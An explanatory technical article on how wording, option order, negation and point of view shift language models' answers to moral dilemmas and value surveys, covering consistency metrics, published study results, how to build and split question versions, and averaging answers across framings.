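# Techniques for making language model value judgments consistent across framings

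## What framing does to value answers and how it is measured

People ask chat assistants built on language models for advice about family quarrels, medical decisions and promises they would like to break. Researchers also give the models survey questions to find out which moral and political positions their answers favour. Both uses assume that the answer depends on what the question asks, but it often also depends on the wording, the order of the options, or a remark that hints at the answer the user would like. Researchers have tried several ways of reducing this dependence on framing, from averaging answers over rewordings of the question to training the model further.

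Suppose a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Option A is to refuse and option B is to assist, and a model answers "A". If we swap the options so that A means assisting, and the model answers "A" again, it has reversed its advice.

The dilemma comes from MoralChoice, a survey that Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave to 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). The two answers here are invented, but real models do this. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet reversed the options on the survey's 680 ambiguous dilemmas, and a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, changed its verdict on 14.3% of them. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports one case from a test of social bias in which a model picked key A with probability 0.83 when it stood for "poor people" and 0.84 when it stood for "rich people".

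A value judgment is a model's answer to a question about what is right, better or preferable, where there is often no agreed correct answer. A version of a question is one way of asking it, including its wording, option order, labels and format. Framing is how a question is presented, as distinct from the facts and choices it contains. A framing family is one kind of change in presentation, such as paraphrase, option order, negation or a leading remark. Invariance means giving the same answer, or the same probabilities over answers, to every version of a question.

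Consistency across framings has to be judged by the content of an answer, because the same word can favor different outcomes. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend waits for instructions and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer, so "no" leaves it suffering. In the other, the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes and the question is whether to stop the friend, so "no" lets it die. To favor the same outcome both times, a model must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Across 218 such pairs, eight models did so at rates from 44.0% (Gemma-3-12B) to 84.4% (Llama-3.1-70B). These rates describe hard cases, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated adherents of five moral philosophies disagreed. Some moral theories also distinguish doing harm from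 allowing it, so answering "no" to both questions is not clearly a mistake.

Invariance matters for two practical reasons. A survey of a model's values is of little use to researchers if the result changes with the layout of the questionnaire, as Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*. Two people with the same trouble may also get opposite advice because they tell the story differently, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, treat as a question of fairness. Perfect invariance is too much to expect, since human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in models. Stability is also not enough on its own, because, as Shen and colleagues observe, a probing method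 that gave every option equal probability on every question would be perfectly robust but meaningless.

### Sampling noise and framing effects

A language model does not hold one answer ready. For each version of a question it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and many replies mean the same thing ("A", "I would refuse", "My answer is A"). Scherrer and colleagues therefore define the probability of an action as a sum over replies:

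$$p(a \mid v) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p(s \mid v)$$

Here $v$ is a version, $s$ is a possible reply, and $c(a)$ is the set of all replies that amount to choosing action $a$. Many companies do not reveal these probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten replies per version on the ambiguous dilemmas and counting how many chose each action. Small samples give rough estimates. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five draws at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the draws are).

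A model's answer can change for two unrelated reasons. Sampling noise can produce different replies to the same version of a question, and a framing effect can change the answer probabilities between versions. A researcher who draws one reply per version sees the two mixed together.

The mixture has a simple form when there are two options. If the model refuses with probability $p$ in one version and $q$ in another, one draw from each will disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two draws from the first version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two from the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of those two noise rates from the disagreement across versions leaves $(p-q)^2$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, the versions disagree 42% of the time and noise alone would give 33%, so framing adds only 9 points even though it moved the refusal probability by 30. Single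 draws therefore hide moderate framing effects, and a flip rate without a repeated-run baseline is hard to interpret. The 14.3% for Gemma has this weakness, since De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7.

Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the noise because the model always gives its most likely reply. But a shift in an answer's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a complete change of answer.

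### Three measures

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes between two versions. For $n$ questions, with $\hat{a}_i(v)$ the answer to question $i$ in version $v$,

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_i(v) \neq \hat{a}_i(v')\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree.

The consistency ratio covers any number of versions at once. It is the share of versions that give the majority answer:

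$$C_i = \frac{\max_a n_i(a)}{N_i}$$

where $n_i(a)$ is the number of versions of question $i$ that produced answer $a$ and $N_i$ is the number of versions. A ratio of 1 means complete agreement. The lowest possible value depends on the number of options: 0.5 with two, 0.25 with four. High values also flatter. If nine versions out of ten agree, the ratio is 0.9, yet two versions picked at random will disagree 20% of the time.

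The L1 distance compares probabilities instead of final answers:

$$D = \sum_a \left| p(a \mid v) - p(a \mid v') \right|$$

The L1 distance between two answer distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 2, when they do not overlap. Some papers report half this value, called the total variation distance. Others, including one by Shen and colleagues, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two.

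These measures can rank the same questions in different orders. The table gives invented probabilities for three two-option dilemmas in four versions each.

| Dilemma | Probability of the first action, versions 1 to 4 | Flip between versions 1 and 4 | Consistency ratio | L1 distance, versions 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted suicide | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 | no | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| White lie | 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.48 | yes | 0.50 | 0.08 |
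| Broken promise | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | yes | 0.75 | 1.80 |

The assisted-suicide answer is perfectly stable by flip rate and consistency ratio, and the white-lie answer is the least stable of the three. L1 distance reverses the order of these two, because the white-lie answer barely changes while the assisted-suicide answer moves from near certainty to nearly even odds. The flip rate also depends on which versions are compared, and it is zero for all three dilemmas between versions 1 and 2.

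Real data also show that answers can flip more often even when probabilities move less. Shen and colleagues found that most models without instruction training changed their top answer more often than their instruction-trained counterparts, although their probabilities moved less, because the probabilities of their options were closer to begin with. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports that, in a text classification test, shuffling the choices flipped one model's answers on 61.7% of comparisons in one dataset and 76.7% in another, while the total variation was larger in the first (0.554 against 0.450). In the same test, reordering the choices moved a second model's probabilities about four times as far as noise did, measured by repeating an identical request.

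### How large the effect is

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, asked whether opinion questions are more fragile than factual ones. They took three sets of multiple-choice questions with fixed answers (the exam questions of MMLU, the school science questions of ARC, and CulturalBench-Easy) and three sets of opinion items (the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey). They altered the prompts in seven ways and ran models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. These are the mean consistency ratios:

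| Change to the prompt | Objective questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout and format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Opinion answers are less stable in every row, though the gap is small where only the wording changes. The figures in the option-order row are surprisingly low. If the opinion items had four options, a model that answered at random would average 0.53 over four orders, and it would take dozens of orders for that average to fall to about a third. A value of 0.328 suggests that the answers changed systematically with the order of the options.

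Two opposite behaviours would produce that, depending on how the researchers compared answers. If they translated each letter back into the option it stood for, a model that always picks the same position scores 0.25 over a full rotation of four options. If they compared the raw letters, a model that always picks the same option scores 0.25 even though it is perfectly invariant, because its letter changes with every rotation. Kamal and colleagues describe mapping substituted labels back to their originals. For shuffled options they write only of "tracking the correct answer when one exists", which does not settle how they handled opinion items, and they do not say how many orders they used.

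The objective column offers a partial check on the mapping. The share of versions with the correct answer cannot exceed the share with the majority answer, so if the mapping was right, these models averaged at most 48.5% correct on exam, science and culture questions after the options were reordered. Small models might do that badly, and the paper names only model families, not sizes. But 48.5% is a low ceiling for instruction-trained models, which is a reason to suspect the comparison. Until someone confirms whether the mapping was right, the 0.157 gap between objective and opinion questions under reordering is weak evidence. The paraphrase figures don't have this problem because the options stay in the same order.

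Studies that compare answers by content find a substantial but less extreme order effect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a base model chose the same content in all four answer orders on 75.7% of a set of moral exam questions, so its mean consistency ratio is at least 0.82. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small base model (3.5 billion parameters) on survey questions with the response scales reversed. After mapping the answers back, it found an average difference of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

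Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how wording and narration affect judgments of everyday dilemmas, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in eleven ways while preserving the conflict. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and judged that all of them preserved the conflict. Four models could then blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. A further test on a smaller sample changed only the instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

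| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three repeated runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface details | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive line | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
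| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| No instructions, free-form advice | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits fall largely within the noise, but these edits probably do cause some flips, because the noise figure is too high for a fair comparison. It is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the unchanged text were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a single verdict that differs from the majority of those three. Where verdicts split between two categories, a fresh run on the same text would differ from that majority only a third to two thirds as often as the three runs fail to agree. The comparable noise is therefore roughly 3% to 5.5%. The point-of-view effect is far above both noise figures.

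The larger rates at the bottom of the table are less comparable than they look. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that instructions matter more than anything in the story, but they measured the instruction effects on only 100 texts, 25 from each blame category. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable, so the smaller sample has a larger share of less stable cases. The free-form figure also depends on another model that sorted the advice into verdicts, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

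Not every flip in the table is a failure. A line reporting what friends think may be weak evidence about who was in the wrong, so the paper interprets the persuasion results cautiously. It also notes that changing the narrator can alter how much intent or agency the story implies. Still, some reactions are odd. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to bring on her anxiety. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

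All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. Longer deliberation did not help at the time. Four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the smaller sample.

Rewriting a dilemma is more likely to flip a model's verdict when its verdicts on the original text already vary. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected fifteen verdicts on each of 200 unaltered posts. Using fitted curves, they estimated that the chance of a flip under rewriting was 15% to 25% where the verdicts were nearly unanimous and 35% to 55% where they were widely spread.

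## Choosing the versions of a question and holding some back

Every technique for steadying a model's answers starts from a set of versions that ought to get the same answer. If some of them ask a different question, the flip rate counts sensible answers as faults, and training on them teaches the model to ignore real differences. Developers can build the set in four steps, ideally before they look at any model's answers:

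1. List the framing families that matter for the intended use.
2. Write several versions of each question in every family.
3. Check that each version still asks the original question, and drop those that do not.
4. Divide the questions, versions and families between development and testing.

### Listing the framing families

Each family needs a way of changing the question and a rule for recognising the same answer afterwards.

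| Family | What changes | What counts as the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The wording of the question | The same option |
| Option order and labels | Each option's position or letter | The same option text, whatever its letter |
| Negation | "Should" becomes "should not" | "Disagree" in place of "agree" |
| Point of view | Who tells the story | Blame for the same person |
| Leading remark | A line hints at an answer | The same option |
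| Language | English becomes, say, Spanish | The translated option |

A model's judgment can stay the same across one family of versions but change across another. In the Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the judgment on 37.9% of dilemmas stayed the same under surface edits but changed when the point of view changed.

Families also overlap, because translating a question also rewords it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects by giving models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, then a paraphrased version in the same languages. The differences between languages persisted, but the estimates for individual models could change substantially with the wording. Answers to the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.920 in English, 0.927 in Spanish and 0.944 in French. These correlations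 don't rule out a shift shared by all the answers, since the correlation would still be 1 if every answer moved one step towards "agree".

### Writing paraphrases and checking them

Writing hundreds of paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers often ask a language model for them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, needed reworded opinion questions for fine-tuning. They took the originals from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, some of which are sentence fragments that the answer options complete. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only the fragment from one such question, it misread the question and wrote five versions that nobody could answer with the original options. All five rewrites fit the options once the prompt included them.

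Their generating prompt therefore lists the options and calls for rewrites that vary the survey question's structure but keep its meaning. Only the question may change, and its natural answers must be exactly those options. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a riskier instruction. It told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", and a natural completion may not be the one the options supply.

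Liu and colleagues then filtered the rewrites with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They used it to turn each rewrite and its original into vectors, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and kept the rewrite only if the two vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Next, they asked Qwen3-8B to judge, yes or no, whether the answer options made sense for each remaining rewrite. For four questions, fewer than five rewrites passed, so the researchers wrote the missing ones themselves.

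These checks can still miss a reversal of meaning. "Which statement is furthest from your views?" shares most of its words with "Which statement is closest to your views?", so it may well score above 0.80. The same options also fit both questions. A safer validation prompt would show the two questions side by side and ask whether anyone could honestly choose different options for them.

Liu and colleagues also generated up to 20 more versions of each question by replacing single words with synonyms. They describe a similarity filter for these versions but no check against the options. One version they kept reads "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." Such a sentence may do no harm among thousands of training examples, but if a model changes its answer to it in a test set, the odd English could be the reason.

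The choice of paraphrasing model affects how often a question keeps its meaning. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific data, reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. The original meaning was kept in 96% of paraphrases from GPT-OSS 20B, 78% from Qwen3 4B and 62% from Gemma 3 27B. At least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent, so checking only for fluency would have missed most of the bad ones.

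Paraphrases that change the question inflate the measured flip rate. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model flips on 10% of faithful paraphrases and 30% of those that change the question. The same model's measured flip rate would be 10.8% if 96% of the paraphrases were faithful, and 17.6% if only 62% were.

People can check a sample and leave the rest to a model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used this procedure on paraphrased answers rather than questions. The researchers read 40 at random and judged 39 valid, then had GPT-5 mini check all 400, and it flagged nine. Finding one error in 40 gives only rough assurance, since the true error rate could still be about one in eight. Moral dilemmas probably need a larger sample, because changing one word can alter who is at fault.

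Researchers should also set the rules for excluding paraphrases before they see any results. Otherwise they can dismiss an unwelcome flip by deciding that the paraphrase was faulty. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models simulate survey respondents, set its exclusions in advance for a set of value questions. A script applied a fixed list of wording exclusions and kept 89 of 108 pairs of originals and paraphrases. The researchers also scored all 108 pairs, so readers can see whether the exclusions changed the result.

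### Negation

Negation is the hardest family to use correctly because a model must reverse its answer to favour the same outcome, as with the questions about the injured deer.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested this on 16 models with 14 dilemmas from seven domains, including medicine, finance and war. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four forms. Each model answered each form of each dilemma 30 times at a temperature of 0.7, for about 27,000 answers. The table shows how often the answers endorsed the action, counting "disagree" as endorsement for the two negated forms.

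| Proposal | Four small open-weight models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should [action] | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| They should not [action] | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should [goal] even if it means they must [action] | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not [goal] if it means they must [action] | 100% | 57% | 44% |

Only the top two rows isolate negation. The forms with a goal also add a condition and a sympathetic aim, as Elkins and Chun acknowledge. Someone who opposes robbery may still disagree that a father "should not save his daughter", and in the table that disagreement counts as support for robbery.

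Even the top two rows need care, because "should not" is not the exact opposite of "should". A person who thinks the action is required or wrong will agree with one and disagree with the other. A person who thinks it is optional can reasonably disagree with both, but no coherent view leads to agreement with both.

Let $p_0$ be the rate of agreement with "should" and $p_1$ the rate of agreement with "should not". If the model treats every action as either required or wrong, then

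$$p_0 + p_1 = 1$$

If a model's rates of agreement with "should" and "should not" add up to less than 1, it may regard some actions as optional, but a sum above 1 is always a fault. Elkins and Chun found that the sum was 0.54 below 1 for the small open-weight models, 0.08 below for the US models, and 0.16 above for the Chinese models. The small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" about 23% of the time. Their 77% endorsement rate therefore reflects a tendency to disagree with either proposal and is poor evidence that they favour the actions.

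Two annotators read 198 responses from all the models, including the written reasons, and their final coding found only one response that treated the action as optional. This gives little evidence that the small models simply held that view, though the format may have discouraged it, since the models had to agree or disagree before giving a reason. The format also distorted the results. Of 102 responses that counted as endorsements, 39 were not genuine, including 25 that opposed the action. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models as a whole endorsed the action 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not". Simple averages of the table's figures over the 16 models instead rise from 28% to 42%. The corrected rates come from a small sample, so even the direction of the shift is uncertain.

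A third answer, such as "either choice is acceptable", improves a negation test a lot because it covers the view that the action is optional. If the only answers are "agree" and "disagree", researchers can count agreement with both proposals as an error and report disagreement with both separately.

### Excluding changes that alter the moral facts

Some rewrites keep the available actions the same but add a reason to choose differently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) deliberately creates such rewrites for 302 dilemmas from the MoralChoice survey. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. One variant adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds the hostages' terrified screams, and in a third the hostages are "your family".

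Nearly all of the 22 models Sauter and Schirmer tested became more willing to break the moral rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted in the same direction in a survey of 132 participants on 20 of the dilemmas. The share who chose to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when the victim was close to them, 10.5 points with the emotional detail and 8.3 points when the benefits were explicit. Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the models' shift may come from extra text of any kind. Extra text does not explain the shift for the family variant, which is barely longer than the original.

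Many people believe they owe more to their relatives than to strangers, so a model that answers differently about a brother than about a stranger is not making a framing error. Training it to give the same answer in both cases would impose a contested moral view.

A workable rule is to exclude a version if a reasonable person could cite the difference as a reason for a different answer. This excludes the family variant and the one with added benefits. It keeps a reordering of the options, because an option's place in the list is not a moral reason to choose it. Evidence that a change also shifts human answers is not enough to exclude it, since order and wording shift them too.

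The rule is harder to apply to the screams, because one reader might say that the hostages' terror was already obvious and another that the recording shows how badly they are suffering. Two people can apply the rule independently, and developers can put the versions the two disagree on into a separate group that they measure but never train on. The paired questions about the injured deer belong in that group too.

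*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) follows the same principle by grouping versions instead of excluding them. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote three questions that hint at one school of moral thought, such as duty-based ethics, without naming it. They scored consistency only within each group of questions because they expected answers to differ between schools.

### Three levels of generalization

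A technique can look effective because the test resembles the material its developers used. The claim that it works on something new can mean three different things:

- **New questions.** The framings are familiar, but the dilemmas are new.
- **New wordings within a known family.** Developers used some paraphrases or formats and test on others of the same kind.
- **A new family.** Developers used paraphrases, for example, and test on negation.

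Training can affect a model's answers to new wordings of its training questions much more than its answers to new questions. Liu and colleagues trained models on 25 rewrites of each survey question, labelled with the majority answer of one of two groups, such as Democrats or Republicans. They tested the models on the original wording of those questions, which had been left out of training, and on different questions. They measured how far a model's answers leaned towards one group, from 0 for an even split to 50 for complete agreement with one side. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average lean on party questions was 35.5 points on the original wordings and 18.8 on the different questions. On questions that divided people by education, it was 37.3 and 9.2. Testing only on reworded training questions would have hidden most of the drop. These figures are for learned opinions, though, and consistency may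 spread differently.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains a model to give the same answer across prompt formats, then tests it on new formats from the same family. The tasks don't involve values; the model must decide whether one statement follows from another. On one dataset with ten formats, the researchers trained on five and tested on the other five. On three datasets with 15 formats each, they kept five for testing and trained on either five or ten. Agreement on the unseen formats generally rose with the number of training formats. On one dataset, results dipped slightly with ten training formats and improved with 15, but training on all 15 left no unseen formats, so that improvement is not evidence of generalization.

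A new family is the hardest test. It is also the closest to ordinary use, because users phrase questions in ways that developers did not list.

### A split for 300 dilemmas

Suppose a team has 300 dilemmas and wants to train a model to answer them consistently. It writes eight templates for asking for a verdict and uses them for every dilemma. It assigns 150 dilemmas to training, 50 to development and 100 to testing. It trains on five templates, with the options in both orders, and holds back the other three. On the development dilemmas, it also tries changes in point of view to help choose between training settings. It saves negation for the final test.

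| What the test measures | Dilemmas | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | 100 test dilemmas | Five training templates |
| New wordings | 150 training dilemmas | Three held-out templates |
| New questions in new wordings | 100 test dilemmas | Three held-out templates |
| A new family | 100 test dilemmas | Negated proposals |

All versions of a test dilemma must stay out of training and development. If the team trained on one version and tested on another, the model could do well on "new questions" by remembering the dilemma. In an experiment on steering a model, Sauter and Schirmer set aside 32 of the 108 dilemmas that had all three variants and used the same 32 to test every variant. The team should also run the final test only once. If it keeps adjusting the method after seeing the negation results, negation has become part of development.

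With 100 test questions, the flip rate is still quite uncertain. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, which for a flip rate $F$ on $n$ questions, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{F + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If 20 of the 100 answers flip, the interval runs from 13.3% to 28.9%. The interval for Elkins and Chun's 39 mistaken endorsements out of 102 is similarly wide, from 29.4% to 47.9%.

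If only 10 answers flip after training, the interval is 5.5% to 17.4%. The two intervals overlap, but the team tested the same questions both times, so it can compare the answers question by question. If training fixed 14 flips and caused 4 new ones, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If it fixed 17 and caused 7, the flip rates are the same as in the first case, but the p-value is about 0.06. Reporting the numbers of fixed and new flips is therefore more informative than reporting the two rates.

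Adding more versions of the same dilemmas does not solve the problem, because answers to one dilemma tend to be correlated. Elkins and Chun asked each model for up to 1,680 answers, but on only 14 dilemmas. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates across the four proposals was 37 points, with an interval from 16 to 62.

Testing on more dilemmas narrows the margin of error. Measuring a flip rate of 20% to within 5 points either way takes about 246 dilemmas. The team could test on all 300 of its dilemmas by dividing them into three groups of 100 and training three times, each time testing on the group it left out. This would narrow the margin to about 4.5 points, but it takes three times as much training, and the result applies to the training method rather than to any one of the three models.

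## Averaging answers over rewordings and option orders

The simplest use of a set of versions is to ask the model all of them and combine the answers into one, a technique known as prompt ensembling. Anyone who can send questions to a model can do this, because it needs no access to the model's internals. It has three steps:

1. Map each reply to the action it favours, whatever its letter.
2. Estimate the probability of each action under each version.
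3. Combine those probabilities into a single answer.

Most published uses of this method are surveys of a model's values. A company could also run the steps in the background of a chat product and give the user the combined answer instead of the answer to their exact wording.

### Six forms of one dilemma

Scherrer and colleagues put every MoralChoice dilemma to each model in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions. One template asks for a letter, one asks the model to repeat the action it prefers, and one asks whether it prefers one action to the other. A rule-based program then matched each reply to an action. The survey has 680 ambiguous dilemmas and 687 clear ones, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers drew ten replies per form for the ambiguous dilemmas and five for the clear ones.

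They combined the forms with a weighted average:

$$\bar p(a) = \sum_{v} w_v \, p(a \mid v)$$

Here $w_v$ is the weight of version $v$, and the weights add up to 1. Scherrer and colleagues call $\bar p(a)$ the marginal action likelihood, which is the chance that the model picks action $a$ when someone asks in a randomly chosen version. They gave all six versions equal weight because nobody knows how often real users choose each one, and they warn that other weights can lead to other conclusions.

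Averaging also requires a rule for refusals. Scherrer and colleagues entered 0.5 for any form on which a model gave no valid answer. If a model picks action 1 with probability 0.9 on four forms and refuses to answer the other two, its average is 0.77, the same as that of a less certain model that answered all six. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which asks models about cultural values, handles a similar problem more carefully. It marks the spread of a model's answers to a question as undefined when fewer than two replies are valid, because a spread of zero would make refusal look like perfect stability.

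An average near 0.5 can mean that the model is unsure in every form, or that it is sure in each form and the forms disagree. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two with entropy, which measures how evenly a probability is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

With two actions, entropy runs from 0 for a certain choice to 1 for even odds, and a split of 80 to 20 gives about 0.7. The entropy of the averaged answer breaks exactly into two parts:

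$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} H(p_v) + \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v} \mathrm{KL}(p_v \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$V$ is the number of versions, all weighted equally. The first part is the model's average uncertainty within a single form. The second part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, so it grows as the answer distributions differ more between forms. Scherrer and colleagues subtract this second part from 1 and call the result question-form consistency.

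Separating uncertainty within each form from inconsistency between forms distinguished models that had looked alike. On the clear dilemmas, six of the smallest models gave uncertain averaged answers. Three of them, all from OpenAI, were confident within each form but inconsistent between forms, and a manual reading traced this to option order and differences between templates. The other three, from Google and the BigScience project, were fairly consistent between forms but unsure within each one. Averaging over forms helps the first group much more, because its uncertainty comes from the forms.

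### One dilemma in two orders

Suppose a model favours action 1 over action 2, but also favours whichever option comes first. We can measure both effects in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model chooses action 1. The log-odds are 0 at even odds and positive when the model leans towards action 1. Suppose the model's preference shifts the log-odds by 0.4 towards action 1, and its position bias shifts them by 1.0 towards the option listed first.

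When action 1 comes first, the two pulls add up to 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80. When it comes second, they oppose each other and add up to $0.4 - 1.0 = -0.6$, which gives a probability of 0.35. On the same dilemma, the model seems to favour action 1 strongly in one order and oppose it mildly in the other.

| Way of combining | Result for action 1 |
|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 0.58 |
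| Average the log-odds, then convert back | 0.60 |
| Vote over the two top answers | Tie |

Averaging the log-odds returns exactly 0.4, the preference the example started with. The reason is that the position bias enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\frac{(s + b) + (s - b)}{2} = s$$

where $s$ is the preference and $b$ the position bias. Averaging the probabilities does not recover $s$, though it always lands on the correct side of 0.5. It shrinks the preference as the bias grows. With a position bias of 3.0, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.07 and their mean is only 0.52, while the log-odds still average to 0.4. A vote ties whenever the bias is larger than the preference, so it fails in exactly the cases that need correcting.

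The entropy split also applies here. The averaged answer has an entropy of 0.98, of which 0.83 is uncertainty within each order and 0.15 is disagreement between the orders. Question-form consistency is therefore 0.85, which seems high given that the model reverses its advice when the options are swapped.

Averaging log-odds has drawbacks. If action 1 never appears in ten replies, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity, so the researcher has to adjust the counts first. One very confident version can also outweigh all the others. With probabilities of 0.999, 0.3 and 0.3 for action 1, the log-odds average gives 0.85, the plain average gives 0.53, and a vote picks action 2. The plain average estimates how often a user given a randomly chosen version would get action 1. The log-odds average estimates what the model would choose without the bias, provided the bias is a constant added to every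 answer.

The plain average depends on how many versions use each option order. If 70% of the versions in this example put action 1 second, the average drops to 0.49 and the verdict reverses. There is no reason to accept such an imbalance in option orders, so both should appear equally often.

### Biases that survive the swap

A model might favor whichever option comes first, and favor it more strongly when that option is the refusal. Suppose action 1 is assisting, action 2 is refusing, and the preference for action 1 is still 0.4. Being listed first now adds 0.4 to the model's preference for action 1, or 1.6 to its preference for action 2.

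The log-odds of action 1 are $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ when it comes first and $0.4 - 1.6 = -1.2$ when it comes second. They average to $-0.2$, so the ensemble recommends refusing although the preference alone favours assisting. In general the average is

$$s + \frac{b_1 - b_2}{2}$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the position bonuses for the two actions. Only a difference between the bonuses causes trouble.

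This is undetectable from the two orders alone, because a model that prefers refusing by 0.2 and has an ordinary position bias of 1.0 produces the same two numbers, 0.8 and $-1.2$. Two measurements cannot determine three unknowns. Repeating the same two versions would not help, so the only remedy is to vary something else.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, did this on a large scale, with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. For each pair of versions that differ in one respect, he takes the probability of endorsing a course when that respect favours it ($p_+$) and when it does not ($p_-$), and computes

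$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The sum estimates the model's stance and the difference estimates its bias, because the other quantity cancels in each case. In the example with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.35, the stance is 0.16 and the bias is 0.45, on scales from $-1$ to 1.

The answer to a yes-or-no question can reflect several biases at once. The model may favor the word "yes", the answer printed first, or whatever the question proposes. Huang calls the last of these verdict attachment. To separate these biases, he compared "approve" with "oppose" questions, reversed the printed order of the answers, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had the largest overall yes-no bias, $-0.91$. This came from preferences for the word "no" ($-0.70$) and for the answer printed later ($-0.21$), with almost no verdict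 attachment.

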